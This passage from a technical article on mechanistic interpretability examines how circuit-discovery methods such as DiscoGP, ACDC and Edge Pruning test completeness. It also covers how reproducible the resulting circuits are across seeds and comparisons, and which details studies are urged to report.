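*L* = *L*faith + λc *L*complete + λs *L*sparse.

*L*faith rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer, and *L*sparse penalises its size. To compute *L*complete, DiscoGP reverses the mask, so only the parts outside the circuit stay on. It then measures the cross-entropy between this remainder's predictions and a uniform distribution over the possible answers. With two answers, this term has a minimum of 0.69 nats, reached when the remainder gives each answer a probability of 50%.

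The table compares ACDC with the version of DiscoGP that prunes only edges. In the agreement task, the model chooses a pronoun such as "themselves" or "herself" to match the subject.

| Task | DiscoGP circuit alone | Model without it | ACDC circuit alone | Model without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95.5% | 21.0% | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Names | 100% | 57.5% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Facts | 96.6% | 0.34% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

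The names task shows that if the rest of the model fails once a circuit is removed, this is only weak evidence that the circuit is complete, because splitting the model can break both parts. ACDC's circuit does better on this test than DiscoGP's, but it barely beats guessing when everything else is set to zero. On the agreement task, the remainder scores 21%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may still contain useful information that now favours the wrong form.

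The penalty doesn't help with the missing route in the example either. Removing A and R already makes the model give the same answer to every prompt, and removing B as well changes nothing, so adding B to the circuit doesn't lower *L*complete. The penalty would help if A and B affected the output separately, because the model could then still do the task through B after the circuit was removed.

Tests that change the parts of the network outside a circuit can still narrow the choice. In the toy network of *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but one did best on these tests. Versions of that circuit with the same nodes but different edges still had identical scores.

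### Searching for a different circuit

If a model has several circuits for a behaviour, researchers can search for them deliberately. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a DiscoGP mask on GPT-2, then a second one with an added penalty for each edge the first had kept. On the names task, this gave circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100% accuracy. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46.

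Removing either circuit lowered the model's accuracy to about 46%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, and that a discovered circuit is only one of them.

The removal test makes this conclusion doubtful. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model can no longer do the task. A fully separate mechanism would still have worked. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 shared edges, or perhaps the second works only when the rest of the model is set to zero.

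Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three edges, which runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head in layer 10 to the output. The circuit alone was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Ablating edges one at a time would therefore make all three look unimportant. Any two of the three edges are enough but one is not, so they form neither an AND gate nor an OR gate.

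Pruning can find different circuits even without the extra penalty. In 20 ordinary runs that differed only in their random starting values, the circuits had 987 edges on average, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. That is a strict criterion, since an edge with a 90% chance of selection in each run would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time. But the runs used 6,560 different edges in total, so each of those edges appeared in only 3 of the 20 runs on average.

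Much of this variation depends on how the search is trained. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning on task loss, the two least similar circuits for the names task shared 6.4% of their edges. When they trained it to match the full model's predictions, the least similar pair shared 34%. They attribute the higher overlap to edges that preserve the model's predictions for irrelevant words. This explanation is plausible, but matching the model also excludes circuits that reach the right answer but make predictions that contradict the model's.

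The choice of ablation also affects how consistent the circuits are. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. Of the edges found in at least one run, 29% appeared in every run with counterfactual patching, compared with 4% with zero ablation. A large number of possible circuits may therefore reflect a permissive test as well as redundancy in the model.

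They also offer a theoretical explanation. A large model has so many possible subsets of edges that some with little overlap should contribute almost the same amount to the output. Their theorem assumes that two such subsets exist and proves that both preserve the model's answers if the right answer leads by a large enough margin. It doesn't show how common such pairs are in trained models.

### How the comparison changes the result

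Even when the circuits are fixed, how similar they appear depends on how one compares them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied this with models trained to write proofs in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics. The model receives some known statements and a goal, and must write the next command, called a tactic. If *p* and *q* are known and the goal is "(*p* and *q*) or *r*", the right tactic combines *p* and *q* to prove the left side.

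Four of the nine tasks need a single rule and five combine rules. Sheng and Fu randomised the names and added irrelevant statements to vary the surface of a problem without changing the rules needed to solve it. Their main models have the same dimensions as the eight-layer model described earlier, but even the sparsest keeps 10% of its weights. They extracted three kinds of graph from each model.

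| Graph | Nodes it can contain | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Core circuit | Attention output channels and MLP neurons | Learned mask with the best accuracy |
| Extended support graph | Reads, queries, keys, values, MLP neurons and writes | Learned mask with the best accuracy |
| Fixed-loss pruning graph | Same as the extended support graph | Smallest tested set of top-ranked nodes that meets a target loss |

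The fixed-loss graph is closest to Gao and colleagues' method. At the main target of 0.12 nats, it contained about 42,000 nodes on average, far too many to read.

Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights at zero, after reinforcement learning on the combined tasks. They took the ten highest-scoring items from each model and divided the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. A score of 0.163 means roughly three of the ten match.

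| Items compared | Overlap on solved prompts | Overlap on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Groups drawn at random, weighted by score | 0.155 | 0.137 |
| Attention heads, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |

The high overlap between heads came almost entirely from ties. The score counts the connections that pass through a head, and many heads had the same count. Suppose 100 heads tie for ten places in both models. If the program always takes the first ten on the list, the overlap is 1, even if the scores contain no information about which heads matter most. Choosing ten at random for each model would give about one shared head and an overlap of about 0.05.

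A separate analysis based on individual weights, which had no ties at the cutoff, found an overlap between heads of 0.006, about what chance would give. This doesn't show that the two models work differently, because head 5 in one model may not do the same job as head 5 in the other. Comparing the groups of connections is fairer, since they record the layer and the types of node, but their overlap was also close to the random baseline.

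A high score can mislead in the same way when the circuits come from one model. Repeated extractions gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections, but in the sparse model, random choices from the available groups gave 0.75 to 0.77.

Some findings held across extractions. Sheng and Fu took models that had been trained differently before reinforcement learning and ranked them by the share of each model's nodes that were in its circuit. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the core extraction, and when they merged or separated queries and keys in the other two graphs. But it was not the same for all three graphs, and for the fixed-loss graph it changed when they raised the target loss from 0.04 to 0.08 nats. A claim that one model has simpler circuits than another is therefore incomplete without the type of graph and the target loss.

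For each combined task, Sheng and Fu ablated the core nodes that did not appear in the circuits for its separate rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed above 99%. These nodes evidently help combine the rules, whether or not another extraction would return exactly the same set. The effect was less consistent in the dense model, where accuracy did not drop on two of the five tasks.

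### Repeating the extraction

Running the search with several seeds shows how much the circuit varies, but not whether the differences matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each extraction three times for their copying task. The edges differed even between repeats, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their tests also detected a real difference in small transformers trained to use two separate mechanisms.

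*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for one model and task. Its circuits overlapped more than random ones of the same size, but their behaviour was almost uncorrelated, with a Cohen's κ of 0.01. The study varied many more choices, including the training objective, the ablation and the size threshold, which may explain the different result. Drori's 100 runs also produced circuits that followed different rules. Researchers need to compare the circuits' predictions on new prompts before treating the circuits as versions of the same mechanism.

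Single neurons are less reproducible than larger units. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) extracted circuits from two protein models, using five seeds for each, and kept the components found in at least four runs. In one model, it kept 149 of the 180 attention heads found in any run, but only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. In the other, it kept 3,510 of 19,233 neurons. Some of the variation may come from the method, which selected a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer.

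Reporting how often each node recurs across circuits gives readers more information than reporting a single circuit. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for edges by pruning one graph with many thresholds. Edges that survive every time form the core, other edges that survive at least half the time are contingent, and the rest count as noise.

These frequencies can mislead when nodes are redundant. If half of 20 runs keep A and R and the other half keep B and R, a consensus circuit of the nodes kept in every run would contain R without either of its inputs, and would fail. It helps to look for nodes that rarely appear together, then ablate them separately and together in the full model. If only the joint ablation impairs the behaviour, the nodes are probably alternatives.

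The runs also have to produce circuits that aren't simply nested inside one another. Parekh points out that if each looser threshold only adds edges to the previous circuit, the edges common to all the circuits are just those of the smallest one. The same problem arises when circuits are made by keeping different numbers of nodes from a single trained mask, so a recurrence count needs separately trained masks. An edge that recurs often isn't necessarily important. In one of Parekh's analyses, the correlation between an edge's frequency and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

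*Certified Circuits* (2026) leaves out any component whose estimated chance of selection is below a threshold. Across 100 image classes, circuits from different seeds overlapped by 0.973 on average. This makes the circuit reproducible, but a reproducible circuit can still lack a redundant node that the method omits every time.

### What to report

Sheng and Fu recommend that studies state which graph they extracted, how they selected and compared the components, and what result a random baseline gives. Readers need at least the following details about a circuit found with mean ablation and a learned mask.

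| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset for the mean | The text used, the number of tokens, and whether each position has its own mean | A mean over the task's prompts can supply information that the circuit would otherwise have to compute |
| Target loss | The value, the answers it covers, the full model's own loss, and the result before and after recalibration | A looser target can remove a route that the model uses |
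| Node types | Where the masks act, which parts have no mask, and whether queries and keys share one | These choices change the number of nodes and edges |
| Seeds | The number of runs, what varied between them, how the final run was chosen, and how often each node recurred | The smallest circuit may be an unusual one |
| Tie handling | How many nodes tied at the cutoff, the rule for choosing among them, and the result with random choices | Mask parameters often reach their upper limit of 1, where their values no longer rank the nodes |
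| Manual edits | Every node removed, merged or rescaled by hand, with the loss before and after | The drawing may be simpler than the circuit that passed the tests |
| Held-out prompts | How they differ from the pruning prompts, and the scores of both the circuit and the full model | New examples of the same pattern may not separate two rules |

Researchers should also release the mask parameters from every run, so that others can look for alternative routes without repeating the training.
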